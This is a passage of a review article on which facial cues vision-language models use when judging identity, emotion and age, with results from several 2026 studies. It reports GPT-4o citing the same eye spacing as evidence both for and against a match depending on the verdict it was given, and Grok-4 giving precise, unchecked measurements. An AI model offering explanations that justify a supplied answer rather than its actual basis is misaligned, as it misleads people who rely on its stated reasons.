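AdaFace's result looks wrong. Sony and colleagues found that AdaFace missed less than 1% of same-person pairs on the same collection at the same false match rate. In the newer test, making the threshold ten times stricter raised the share of missed pairs only from 6.05% to 6.13%, so the missed pairs must have had very low scores. The software may have cropped the wrong person from photographs with several faces, though this is only a guess. Whatever the cause, Gemma's lower equal error rate is poor evidence that it compares faces better than AdaFace does.

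The right-hand column matters more for security, because an equal error rate of 1.3% means accepting one impostor in 77, which is too many for a bank. Estrada-Real and colleagues suggest that the general models did badly there partly because they mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05. Half of the 200,000 pairs showed different people, so a false match rate of 0.01% allows ten false matches. Suppose five different-person pairs score 0.95 and 300 score 0.90. A threshold of 0.90 would produce 305 false matches, so the operator has to set it at 0.95 and reject every same-person pair that scored 0.90.

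### Recognising the person instead of comparing the faces

Many photographs in these collections show public figures, so a model may recognise both pictures as the same celebrity without comparing the faces in detail. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested this by asking models which of four faces matched a reference face. Some faces belonged to celebrities the model could name, and others were computer-generated strangers. All were East Asian men, so the models couldn't use ethnicity or gender to find the match. An image generator had made several pictures of each man in different poses and lighting.

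Shahgir and colleagues also looked inside the models. In each layer, they compared the internal representation of the reference face with those of the four candidates, and counted a success when the right candidate was the most similar. Guessing gives 25%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results were:

| Faces | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Internal comparison, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
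| Celebrities | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Strangers | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

The model contained more information about both kinds of face than it used in its answers. Writing out its reasoning made little difference, so describing a face in words doesn't seem to help much when the face is a stranger's.

To see whether names influenced the comparisons, Shahgir and colleagues applied a model's final decoding step, which turns internal numbers into words, to its earlier layers. When Gemma 3 12B was given a picture of the singer Jungkook, the decoded words were unrelated to the picture until about layer 30. By about layer 34 the decoded word was his name, and in later layers it was the name of his band, BTS. If a name can influence a comparison, a rule that stops a model from naming people in photographs may not stop it from using their names internally.

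Shahgir and colleagues conclude that models do better with things they can name because they match the names instead of the pictures. Their experiments with abstract shapes support this well. Teaching a small model arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes raised its accuracy at matching them from 29% to between 63% and 86%. The evidence from faces is weaker. Qwen3-VL-8B did better with celebrities than with strangers by about 18 percentage points in its immediate answers and 19 in the internal comparison, so the advantage didn't arise when the model turned its internal information into an answer. Names may already have affected the layer with the best result. The image generator may also have drawn celebrities more consistently than strangers because it had learned from many photographs of them.

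This matters for anyone repeating the psychologists' experiments. People also recognise familiar faces differently from how they match strangers, and testing a vision-language model on celebrities may reveal little about how it compares two unknown customers. None of the verification tests above moved or exchanged facial parts, so they can't show whether these models rely more on spacing or on features.

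### "Human" answers without a face

Before comparing two faces, a model has to detect them. People see faces in electrical sockets and wood grain (pareidolia) without mistaking the objects for people. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) used such pictures in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* to test whether a model's answer "human" depends on the arrangement of a face.

They took 400 photographs of objects in which people see something other than a human face, such as an animal's or a cartoon character's. Six models had to sort the face-like part of each photograph into one of five categories: human face, animal face, cartoon face, alien face or none of these. The models also sorted three controls from the same photograph. One was a piece of background, another was the face-like part cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and the last was a plain patch of its average colour. The table shows how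 often each model chose "human":

| Model | Face-like part | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP, larger version | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| ViT (no text input) | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

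Only LLaVA-1.5 and SmolVLM chose "human" mainly when the arrangement was present. The other four models kept choosing "human", or chose it more often, after Chen and colleagues removed the arrangement. Without the controls, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL would have looked almost alike. Qwen2-VL chose "human" when it received no picture, so that answer must have come from the wording of the question or a habit learned in training.

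Chen and colleagues also tested pictures that they had heavily blurred, or scrambled in a way that leaves no recognisable shape, and both versions of CLIP chose "human" for 84% to 98% of them. CLIP's results for shuffled tiles, which still contain pieces of eyes and mouths, therefore don't show that it detects faces by their features in any order. A better explanation is that CLIP always picks the text that fits a picture best, and "none of the above" hardly fits any picture. When Chen and colleagues used four texts for each category and described the last category by its actual content, such as a texture, both versions chose "human" more often for the face-like parts than for any control.

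Rewording the question could also remove the effect. When the question included a note that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, LLaVA-1.5 chose "human" for 96% of the face-like parts and for at least 99% of every control. Testing a single wording therefore can't establish whether a model uses first-order configuration. The generative models in this study were small and fairly old, and larger ones may behave differently.

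A small pilot study, Krútilová's *Faces from Fragments*, points to the same conclusion. Krútilová made 13 new two-tone faces and 8 two-tone objects, and tested whether 20 people and several programs would report a face in them. People reported a face in 94% of the upright faces and 73% of the inverted ones. CLIP labelled all 13 upright faces as faces, but only 5 of the inverted ones. Google's Gemini reported a face in all 13 inverted faces when asked whether there was one, and in 10 when simply asked for a description. It also reported a face in two of the eight objects when asked directly, and in one when asked for a description. There are far too few pictures to compare Gemini with people, but the results show how easily a question that mentions faces could hide an inversion effect.

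Current models can still have trouble putting fragments together. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests this with general pictures. On one set of items, three models answered 18% to 30% correctly, while two people averaged 67%.

### Do stated reasons show the cues a model used?

A vision-language model can explain its verdict, which a face recognition network can't. It would be convenient if the explanation revealed the cues. Sony and colleagues gave GPT-4o 200 pairs of photographs, half of which AdaFace had judged correctly and half wrongly, and asked for an explanation in three ways. They counted how often GPT-4o reached the right verdict:

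| What the question included | Right when AdaFace was wrong | Right when AdaFace was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace's name, score and verdict | 16 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 116 of 200 |
| A score from an unnamed program | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 150 of 200 |
| Only the photographs | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 200 of 200 |

GPT-4o tended to justify whatever verdict it was given. In one pair of photographs, AdaFace had wrongly judged two people to be the same person. GPT-4o cited matching eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions when the question included that verdict, but differences in eye spacing, nose width, jawline and brow shape when it included only the photographs. The same eye spacing can't be evidence for both conclusions, so a mention of it doesn't show that the model measured it or relied on it.

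GPT-4o was partly doing what it was asked. The first question told it to explain why the photographs showed the same person, and a helpful human assistant might also have listed similarities. But GPT-4o sometimes described the mismatches correctly and still accepted the match. Its perfect score with the neutral question doesn't show that its reasons were accurate either, because the score counts only the verdicts. Some of these pairs were also easy to judge from the whole photograph. AdaFace had failed on them because of a bad crop or because the software had picked out the wrong person.

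On 4,000 harder pairs from a surveillance collection, GPT-4o was right 74.5% of the time if its 221 refusals count as errors, and 78.8% if they are excluded. Grok-4 was right on only 58.6%. It leaned heavily towards declaring a match, accepting 91% of the same-person pairs but rejecting only 26% of the different-person pairs. Its explanations nevertheless included precise figures, such as a distance between the eyes equal to 30% to 35% of the face's width. Sony and colleagues don't report checking these figures against the photographs.

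A vision-language model can correctly judge whether two faces match but give reasons that the pictures don't support. In Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, GPT-4o correctly matched a profile view with a frontal one, but its explanation relied on details that can't be compared across the two views. Giving GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores and verdicts from face recognition networks improved their own verdicts, but didn't consistently lead to explanations that the pictures supported.

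The three researchers measured the strength of an explanation by converting its text into an embedding and calculating whether it was more typical of explanations written for same-person pairs or for different-person pairs. They call this measure a proxy, and it can't detect invented details. An explanation that cites matching ears in two photographs will look like strong evidence of a match even if a hat covers the ears in both.

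Training a model to explain its verdicts doesn't necessarily make the explanations reflect how it reached them. In *VerLM*, Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 80,000 pairs of faces with written explanations. Another language model had written these from descriptions of the two faces, after being told whether the faces matched. The trained model therefore learned to imitate justifications of a known answer. One of these justifications names facial hair as the minor difference between two photographs of the same woman. Hannan and colleagues scored the model by how closely its wording resembled such texts, which rewards a plausible reason whether or not it played any part in the verdict.

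Estrada-Real and colleagues tested more directly how much information the reasons contain. They passed two models' similarity scores to a third model, which had to give a final score without seeing the photographs. The lowest equal error rate was 1.17% with the scores alone and 1.22% when the third model also received the written reasons. The rate should have fallen if the reasons contained useful evidence that the scores left out. The reasons did matter when two models strongly disagreed, because the third then usually sided with the lower score. They could also expose errors, such as a model comparing the wrong person in a group photograph.

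The problem also affects judgments other than identity. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the cues 19 models cited matched the models' verdicts rather than the portraits' true origin. A model's reasons for judging somebody's emotion or age deserve the same caution.

### Illusions that a model has read about

Changing a cue and checking the model's answer can still mislead an experimenter if the model learned the expected answer from its training text. Descriptions of the Thatcher illusion are common online, often next to Thompson's portrait. A vision-language model could recognise the portrait and report the expected effect without responding to the picture as people do.

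Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, point to earlier experiments in which models reported famous illusions even in pictures that only resembled them. They studied the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people see as either animal but usually not as both at once. To reduce the influence of memory, they also generated 50 new pictures that look like a bird in one orientation and a rabbit in another. Rotating the picture switched the favoured animal in 37 to 44 of these, depending on the model. Pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side produced no such switch. Because the 50 pictures were new, the models must have responded to what was in them rather than to a memory of the famous drawing.

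The Thatcher illusion should be tested the same way. An experimenter could photograph people who aren't famous, turn the eyes and mouth upside down in half of the pictures, and show the model each picture both upright and inverted. The unaltered inverted faces would serve as fakes. A model that reports flipped eyes in those too is probably repeating what it has read about the illusion. If a model detects the change in upright faces, misses it in inverted ones, and rarely reports it in unaltered faces, its answers follow the human pattern.

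## Which cues decide a model's judgment of emotion?

People combine the top and bottom of a face when they judge its expression, even when asked about only one half. Vision-language models may do this less, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4o reads emotion from upright images of the eyes alone better than people do, so it doesn't need the rest of the face, though it may still use it when it is visible. In an experiment that joined halves of different expressions, models called the halves incompatible more often than people did, possibly because they combined the halves less or because they noticed the splice.

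### How people read an expression

Calder, Young and colleagues (2000) extended the composite test from identity to emotion by joining the top half of one expression to the bottom half of another. *Impaired holistic coding of facial expression and facial identity in congenital prosopagnosia* (Palermo, Willis and colleagues, 2011) used essentially the same design with new photographs of four people, each posing six emotions. In a pilot study, 13 viewers recognised anger, fear and sadness from the top half 80% of the time, and happiness, disgust and surprise from the bottom half 87% of the time. They recognised emotions from whole faces 87% of the time, hardly more often than from these halves. So the eyes and brows are usually enough to recognise fear, and the mouth is usually enough for happiness.

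A conflicting half still changes how people see the other half of a face. *Importance of the Inverted Control in Measuring Holistic Face Processing* illustrates this with a sad top half that looks more negative above a disgusted mouth and more positive above a happy one. Sliding the halves apart makes the sadness easier to see, and turning the picture upside down removes the illusion. The mouth may affect how the eyes look more than the reverse, since the composite effect was quite small when the 17 adults in Palermo and colleagues' comparison group judged the bottom half.

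An expression changes both features and the spacing between them. Suppose Anna's pupils are 60 mm apart, and her mouth is 50 mm wide and 66 mm below her eyes. When she smiles, each corner of her mouth moves 6 mm outwards and 6 mm up. The mouth itself, a feature, has changed: it is now 62 mm wide and curves differently. The distance from each pupil to the corner of the mouth below it has also shrunk, from about 66 mm to 60 mm. Bimler and Paramei (2006), in *Facial-Expression Affective Attributes and their Configural Correlates*, suggest that configural information is important in how people read emotion from expressions. However, the distance to the corner of the mouth also depends on the mouth's shape.

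This makes it hard to repeat the identity experiments, which moved a part of the face in one picture and replaced it in another. Emotion researchers have mostly tested whether viewers combine different regions of the face. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Non-rigid facial movement facilitates holistic processing of emotional faces* that movement strengthens this tendency, so still photographs may understate it.

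### GPT-4o and the eyes

In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which psychologists use to measure how well people infer thoughts and feelings. The viewer sees 36 black-and-white photographs of the eye region and picks the best of four words for each, so guessing gives 25%. Their 2024 preprint reports testing 51 adults with a mixture of upright and inverted photographs. GPT-4o took the test 25 times with every photograph upright and 25 times with every photograph inverted.

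GPT-4o judged emotion from eyes more accurately than people did when the eyes were upright, but less accurately when they were inverted. Inversion lowered people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and GPT-4o's by more than 50. The odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of about 2 for people and almost 12 for GPT-4o.

The upright score could partly reflect memory, because the test dates from 2001 and is so widely used that GPT-4o's training data may have included the photographs and the answers. Strachan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a newer test of 37 colour photographs of White and non-White faces. This test appeared online in April 2024, six months after GPT-4o's training data ended. The results from 400 adults and 400 runs of GPT-4o followed the same pattern as before, so memory of the older test does not explain it. GPT-4o was also more accurate with White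 faces than with non-White ones, while people showed no significant difference.

On the newer test, GPT-4o's accuracy with inverted eyes fell below 25%. Random guessing should score about 25%, so GPT-4o was probably extracting some information from the photographs and misreading it. When it misjudged upright "threatening" eyes, it called them "angry", as people did, but it systematically called the same eyes "scared" when they were inverted, which was the mistake people made least.

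The slope of the eyebrows might explain this error. In an angry face the inner ends of the brows are low, so the brows form a V. When the face is upside down, the V points upwards, and the brows resemble the raised inner brows of a frightened face. A model that read the slope without allowing for the rotation would mistake the angry face for a frightened one. This is only a guess, and GPT-4o may tend to choose certain wrong words whatever the picture shows. An experimenter could test this by giving GPT-4o the same four words with a plain grey patch.

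### Consistent mistakes

Strachan and colleagues also measured how consistently GPT-4o and people made the same mistakes. For each emotion, they ranked the three wrong words from the most to the least often chosen, then fitted the curve

*P*(*x*) = e^(−λ*x*) / (e^(−λ) + e^(−2λ) + e^(−3λ))

where *x* is the rank of a wrong word and *P*(*x*) is its share of the mistakes. If λ is 0, each wrong word gets a third of the mistakes. If λ is 0.69, the shares are 57%, 29% and 14%. GPT-4o had a higher λ than people with both upright and inverted eyes, which means that its mistakes were concentrated on fewer words.

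People made more mistakes when the eyes were inverted, but they still tended to confuse the same emotions. GPT-4o's mistakes with inverted eyes hardly resembled either its own mistakes with upright eyes or people's mistakes with inverted ones. Strachan and colleagues conclude that inversion makes people process the eyes less efficiently but makes GPT-4o process them in a qualitatively different way.

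The difference in consistency is partly expected, because 200 runs of one model should agree more than 200 different people. To allow for this, Strachan and colleagues drew groups of 200 people from a larger dataset, choosing them so that their scores had the same average and spread as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was still far more consistent. But people with similar scores can still have learned to read faces in different ways, whereas every run used the same network. It would be fairer to compare GPT-4o's runs with repeated tests of one person, or to compare the group of people with many different models tested once each. The change in GPT-4o's mistakes after inversion is stronger evidence, because it comes from comparing runs of the same model.

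Consistent mistakes also limit what an operator can gain by asking a model repeatedly. Suppose 40% of people choose the right word for a photograph and 20% choose each of the wrong ones. The most popular answer is right even though most people are wrong. But if a model chooses the same wrong word in nine runs out of ten, more runs won't correct the mistake. In line with this, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) report in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* that models beat people on average at reading emotion from eyes, but groups of people beat groups of models.

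### What the eyes alone can show

GPT-4o's high score on upright photographs of the eye region shows that it can use local information. Because these photographs leave out the mouth, they can't show whether GPT-4o combines the eyes with the mouth, or which region would decide its answer if it saw the whole face.

The test doesn't purely measure single features either. The strip contains two eyes and usually two brows, and the distances and angles between them change with emotion. In Cassidy, Wiley and colleagues' *Orientation Affects Sensitivity to Complex Emotions in Eye Regions*, 40 people chose the right word for about 70% of upright eye regions and 57% of inverted ones. In a further experiment, inversion did not impair people's judgements about animals, so the drop wasn't simply due to a general difficulty with upside-down pictures. Cassidy and colleagues attribute it to disrupted configural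 processing within the eye region, but as with whole faces, some of it could come from the shapes of the features.

Strachan and colleagues did not include such a control for GPT-4o. They note that OpenAI warns in its documentation of difficulties with rotated images, so the loss of more than 50 points may have little to do with faces. GPT-4o also saw only inverted photographs in an inverted run, while people saw both orientations and could easily tell which were upside down.

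Another reason not to treat a good score as evidence of whole-face processing comes from people with congenital prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces. Palermo and colleagues tested 12 people with the condition, who did as well as other adults on three emotion tests, including the older eyes test, but showed a weaker composite effect for expressions. Palermo and colleagues suggest that the participants may compensate by relying more on separate parts of the face. A vision-language model could likewise label emotions very accurately without combining the halves of a face as most people do.

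### Sad eyes above a happy mouth

*Differences in the Ability of Humans and Large Models to Recognize Emotions* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 students and three models, Qwen2.5, Gemma and GPT-4o, on pictures of faces. Some faces joined the top of one expression to the bottom of another, while others showed the same emotion in both halves. Each full run of a model through 120 pictures counted as one "virtual participant". The students and models judged whether each expression was "coordinated", meaning possible on one face, or "mutually exclusive". They also named the emotion and identified the half that had mainly decided their answer. The English text is a machine translation that gives the number of experiments as three in one place and four in another, so the broad results are more reliable than the details.

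Students called the faces coordinated more often than any of the models did. Every group did so more often when the two halves of a face showed the same emotion, so the models did respond to conflict between the halves. Li and colleagues conclude that people combine conflicting cues into a plausible whole, while models match local features to emotions.

A viewer has to consider both halves of a face to judge that they conflict. A model that used only the mouth would detect a happy mouth but no conflict with the sad eyes above it. The models may have read each half separately and then compared the results, which is roughly what Li and colleagues propose. The models may also have been right to report a conflict, since the halves came from different photographs.

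Models might also be readier than students to answer "mutually exclusive". Suppose students call 80% of matching faces and 50% of conflicting faces coordinated, and a model gives that answer for 50% and 20%. The model's overall rate is much lower, but *d′*, the measure of discrimination used earlier for remembered faces, is 0.84 for both (*z*(0.80) − *z*(0.50) for the students and *z*(0.50) − *z*(0.20) for the model). The students and the model would distinguish the two kinds of face equally well, and the model would only be less willing to call a face coordinated. A lower overall rate therefore can't show that a model relies more on parts.

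The visible line between the two halves of the face explains some of the difference between models and people. When Li and colleagues removed it, the models called more faces coordinated, though still fewer than people did. Other traces of the edit may remain, such as a change in lighting or cheeks that don't fit the smile below them, so the remaining difference could still come from the models detecting the edit.

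People can notice that a face is spliced and still process it holistically, unable to see the top half independently of the bottom. *The composite face effect is robust against perceptual misfit* reports that the composite effect for identity persists when the halves visibly don't fit. In a model, the usual misaligned control would distinguish holistic processing from splice detection. Both the aligned and the misaligned pictures contain a splice, so a model that merely detects splices should name the emotion in the top half about equally well in each.

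Some of the mixed faces may be real expressions. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review, describes compound expressions such as "happily surprised" as an established category with its own test collections. Surprised eyes above a smile could be one of these, while sad eyes above a broad grin are harder to explain. An average over all the combinations doesn't show whether models rejected only the implausible ones.

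The models' choices of emotion give more direct evidence about cues. Their mistakes were concentrated, like GPT-4o's in the eyes test, and Gemma labelled every disgusted face as angry. Li and colleagues suggest that models form rigid links between a local feature and a label, such as wide eyes and surprise. A fixed preference for one word could also produce this pattern, and repeated runs of the same model will again tend to give the same answer.

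All the groups said they judged happiness mainly from the lower face and surprise mainly from the upper face. The happiness result fits the earlier work with people. The surprise result fits less well, because Palermo and colleagues' viewers recognised surprise well from the bottom half, though it may be visible in both halves. A model's statement about which half it used deserves the same caution as its reasons for matching two faces.

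Li and colleagues also mapped two models' attention weights, which control how much information a model draws from each part of a picture. Qwen2.5's weights were concentrated on the forehead and eyes. Gemma's were more spread out, with more weight on the mouth when it named an emotion. These maps suggest that the two models use different regions, but they don't establish that either model's answer depends on the regions with the most weight.

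### How the wording changes the judgment

Li and colleagues found that models did best with a short instruction and some example pictures. Longer instructions, including one to ignore the dividing line, made the models' judgements worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the models concentrated on the feature they should have ignored. The instruction also revealed that the picture had a dividing line, which may have encouraged the models to treat the halves as separate.

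Example pictures can change a model's answers without changing how well it perceives faces. If an example labels a slightly odd expression as coordinated, the model learns how much oddness to tolerate. It may then answer "coordinated" about as often as people do, or closer to it, while *d′* stays the same. Experimenters should therefore report *d′* for each wording and give people the same examples as the models.

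The available answers also affect the results. Li and colleagues offered six basic emotions, so nobody could answer "happily surprised". In the eyes test, people had to select one of four words, but GPT-4o wrote its answers freely and sometimes replied that it couldn't tell the emotion from the eyes alone. Strachan and colleagues discarded and replaced the few runs that contained only unusable answers. Their results may not apply to current models, because they tested GPT-4o in August and September 2024.

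An employer who relied on such a model could get a different answer about a worker's mood by rewording the question, or repeat the same mistake about many workers. According to Actu Alt Plus' *IA et émotions au travail* (2026), France has banned the use of AI to read employees' emotions since 2 February 2025, and California will do the same from 1 January 2027, with a penalty of $500 per violation.

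## Which cues decide a model's judgment of age?

Adding a beard or grey hair to a photograph can raise a model's estimate of age by several years without changing the spacing of the eyes, nose and mouth. Models therefore rely partly on features other than spacing. It is harder to say how much they also rely on spacing, because the experiments that added these features did not vary it. Chance also contributes to some of the most striking error rates.

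### Growing up and growing old

The arrangement of facial features is a good guide to a child's age. A young child has a large forehead, a small nose and jaw, and eyes below the middle of the head. The lower face then grows more than the forehead, so the distances from eyes to mouth and from mouth to chin increase relative to head size. In adults, the surface of the face changes more than the bones, which change slowly. Skin wrinkles and sags, hair turns grey, and the lips and eyebrows stand out less from the skin around them (lower facial contrast).

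People also seem to combine parts of a face when they judge age. Gray, Guillemin and colleagues (2019), in *Are the facial gender and facial age variants of the composite face*, studied a composite effect for age, in which one half of a face makes the other look older or younger. As with identity, this effect doesn't show which cue is responsible. Wrinkles around the mouth could make the eyes look older even if the distances between features stayed the same.

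Growth and ageing provide few useful cues to age between 13 and 18. Head proportions are approaching adult values, earlier in girls than in boys, and wrinkles and grey hair are usually decades away. A model trained on people of all ages can learn cues that generally separate adults from children but work badly near 18.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of men and 1% of boys under 18 have beards, and that the figures are 12% at age 19 and 6% at age 17. A beard is then 40 times as common among men as among boys overall, but only twice as common at 19 as at 17. A model that weighted beards according to the overall ratio would tend to overestimate the ages of bearded 17-year-olds. Grey hair is even less useful near the age limit. It helps to separate 60-year-olds from 30-year-olds, but it gives almost no information about whether somebody is 17 or 19.

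Age estimators make larger errors with teenagers than with young children. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested commercial and academic algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and they updated their results in August 2025. On visa photographs taken in Mexico, one algorithm from the French company Idemia was wrong by an average of 0.94 years for six-year-olds, 2.52 years for 17-year-olds and 3.10 years for 30-year-olds. This fits the idea that growth is a strong cue early in life, though the figures don't show which cues the algorithm used.

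### Beards and grey hair

The most direct evidence about cues near age 18 comes from Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*. They took 329 photographs of people aged 10 to 21 and used an image generator to add a beard, grey hair, make-up, wrinkles, or all four together. Five specialised age estimators and three vision-language models (GPT-5-Nano and two versions of Gemini) estimated each person's age before and after the changes.

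Their main measure is the conversion rate. Among the images that a model first judged to show somebody under 18, it is the share that the model judges to show an adult after the alteration. Averaging the results within each kind of model gives:

| Alteration | Change in estimate, specialised | Change in estimate, vision-language | Converted, specialised | Converted, vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
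| Beard | +4.3 years | +2.5 years | 57% | 31% |
| Grey hair | +0.9 years | +4.1 years | 20% | 28% |
| Make-up | −0.3 years | +0.6 years | 39% | 35% |
| Wrinkles | +1.1 years | +2.0 years | 26% | 26% |
| All four | +7.6 years | +7.9 years | 72% | 63% |

The average for all four alterations across the eight models was 69%.

Grey hair is a cleaner test of a single feature than a beard, because it changes only colour and lies outside the region of the eyes, nose and mouth. A beard also hides the chin and jawline, which grow during adolescence, so it may remove evidence of youth as well as add evidence of age. An experimenter could separate these explanations by covering the same area with a plain patch. If the patch raised the age estimates as much as the beard did, the hidden jaw would matter more than the facial hair.

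Specialised age estimators and vision-language models seem to rely on different features. Every specialised estimator had a higher conversion rate for beards than any vision-language model, and grey hair raised the estimates of every vision-language model by more than those of any specialised one. This agrees with the evidence from identity, where some general models did better when the image included the hair and surroundings. But specialised estimators often receive a tightly cropped face, so they may respond less to grey hair because the crop has removed it.

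In six of the eight models, the combined effect of a beard and grey hair on estimated age was within 0.6 years of the sum of their separate effects. For GPT-5-Nano, a beard added 3.9 years, grey hair added 5.2 and the two together added 9.2. A model that weighed each feature separately would produce this pattern, but so could one that combined them in a more complicated way.

### How chance can convert a face

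Averaged over all eight models, make-up changed the age estimates by only 0.05 years, yet it moved 37% of the faces first judged to be under 18 to 18 or over. Shen and colleagues conclude that make-up selectively pushes faces near the age limit over it, but random variation could produce much of the same pattern.

Suppose that redrawing a face changes the estimate at random, upwards as often as downwards, and that the changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s* years. A face first estimated at *m* years then reaches 18 with probability

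*P* = 1 − Φ((18 − *m*) / *s*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. If *m* is 16.5 and *s* is 3, the probability is 1 − Φ(0.5), or about 31%. A face first estimated at 19.5 has the same chance of falling below 18. The average estimate can therefore stay where it was, but the conversion rate counts only the faces that moved up.

Selecting people by a single low estimate can raise the rate further. Suppose a model's estimates for one person average 18 over many photographs, but the first photograph happens to give 16.5. The person is included in the calculation because of that estimate, and a second photograph has an even chance of giving 18 or more.

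A spread of 3 years is close to what Shen and colleagues found. With make-up, 74% of the estimates changed by no more than three years, which fits a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 2.7. At that spread, 29% of faces first estimated at 16.5 would pass, but only 3% of those first estimated at 13. Chance therefore explains the whole 37% only if most of the first estimates were very close to 18 or were low by luck. Make-up may also have really affected the estimates for some faces.

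Estimates vary even when nobody edits the picture. Hanaoka and colleagues ran 33 algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who photographs himself every day in nearly the same pose. From one picture to the next, the estimate changed by an average of 0.95 to 3.10 years, depending on the algorithm. The median, 1.60 years, corresponds to an *s* of about 2.0 if the changes follow a bell curve. That much variation would move 23% of faces from 16.5 to 18 or above. Kalina was an adult in all these pictures, so the variation may differ for teenagers.

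Shen and colleagues report no control in which the generator redraws each face without changing anything, and they didn't measure how much the results varied between repeated edits of the same photograph. The average changes in estimated age are therefore better evidence than the conversion rates, because random changes tend to cancel out in an average. The same generator made the make-up edits, which didn't raise the estimates on average, so it doesn't seem to age every face it edits. This makes it more likely that the beards and grey hair themselves caused the rises in estimated age.

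The conversion rates are harder to interpret. In the vision-language models, beards converted slightly fewer faces than make-up did, even though beards raised the age estimates by about two years more. Subtracting the make-up rate from the others wouldn't correct for this, because the amount of random variation probably depends on the edit. Make-up changes the skin over most of the face, while recolouring the hair can leave the face unchanged.

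### Who counts as converted

The conversion rate is calculated from faces that a model judged to be under 18, and some of these belong to adults. Of the 329 photographs, 161 show people aged 18 to 21. If a model judges a 19-year-old to be 17 before the alteration and 19 after it, the corrected estimate counts as a conversion.

The rate also leaves out minors whom a model judged to be adults before any alteration. DEX, an older estimator, judged only 57 of the unaltered photographs to show someone under 18, although 168 did. It therefore mistook at least 111 minors, or 66%, for adults.

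Most of the models were inaccurate on these photographs to begin with. If the ages were spread evenly within the two groups, answering "17" every time would give an average error of about 3.0 years. One specialised estimator did better, with an average error of 2.71 years, while the other seven models' averages ranged from 3.05 to 6.47 years. Models this poor at telling 15-year-olds from 20-year-olds will often move a face across the age limit after a small change to the picture.

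Some of the rates also depend on few faces. DEX had the highest rate for the four alterations together, at 83%, but this is based on only 41 faces (95% confidence interval 69% to 92%). Another 43 of the original photographs, 81% of them showing minors, are missing from this test because the generator refused them or failed to produce a usable picture. Shen and colleagues suggest that the true conversion rate could therefore be higher, but it could also be lower, because they found younger children harder to convert and the generator may have refused the youngest-looking faces.

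The generator belongs to the same family as one of the tested models, so another generator might give different results. The edits were also all simulated in still pictures, and don't show how a model would respond to real make-up or a false beard on someone moving in front of a camera.

### Drawing one feature at a time

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, avoided the generator in their main experiment. Their software drew stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye make-up on photographs of children and changed nothing else. They tested seven models on three collections of photographs, with an age limit of 13. Here the conversion rate includes only children whom the model had correctly judged to be under the limit. The table gives averages over all models and collections:

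| Drawn feature | Change in estimate | Converted | Fall in the share of all children judged under 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubble | +2.9 years | 20.8% | 16.8 points |
| Lipstick | +1.6 years | 9.9% | 7.2 points |
| Eye make-up | −0.2 years | 4.8% | 1.1 points |
| Moustache | +0.1 years | 2.5% | 0.1 points |

The alterations changed the models' judgments in both directions. Before the alterations, the models correctly judged 87.9% of the photographs to show a child under 13. Eye make-up changed the judgment to 13 or over for 4.8% of these, which is about 4.2% of all the photographs. But the share judged under 13 fell by only 1.1 percentage points, so about 3% of the photographs must have moved the other way, from 13 or over to under 13. For the moustache, the changes in the two directions almost cancelled out, whereas stubble moved about 18% of the photographs to 13 or over and less than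 2% to under 13.

Eye make-up moved far fewer faces over the age limit in the model's judgment than the make-up in the generated pictures did, which suggests that the image generator contributed to the higher rate in those pictures. But the difference may also be because eye make-up covers less of the face and many of the children in the eye make-up test were well below the limit.

Sarridis and colleagues also repeated their test with an image generator. The conversion rate rose from 20.8% to 36.3% for beards and from 2.5% to 15.7% for moustaches, but fell slightly for lipstick, from 9.9% to 8.8%. The researchers attribute such increases to the pictures' greater realism, though the generator may also have changed other parts of the face.

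The averages hide large differences between models. The next table shows how accurate each model was on unaltered photographs and how often two of the drawn features converted a face, averaged over the three collections:

| Model | Average error, unaltered | Converted by stubble | Converted by lipstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.2 years | 3% | 1% |
| ViT-Age | 3.3 years | 23% | 3% |
| FairFace | 3.4 years | 19% | 5% |
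| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.4 years | 11% | 8% |
| MiVOLO | 5.1 years | 55% | 11% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.3 years | 16% | 28% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 9.0 years | 18% | 12% |

MiVOLO responded mainly to stubble and SigLIP2 mainly to lipstick, so age estimators don't all depend on the same features. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is also a poor guide to which features a model uses. LLaVA-1.6 and ViT-Age were almost equally accurate, but stubble changed the age judgment for about eight times as many faces with ViT-Age as with LLaVA-1.6.

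### Stubble on a child's face

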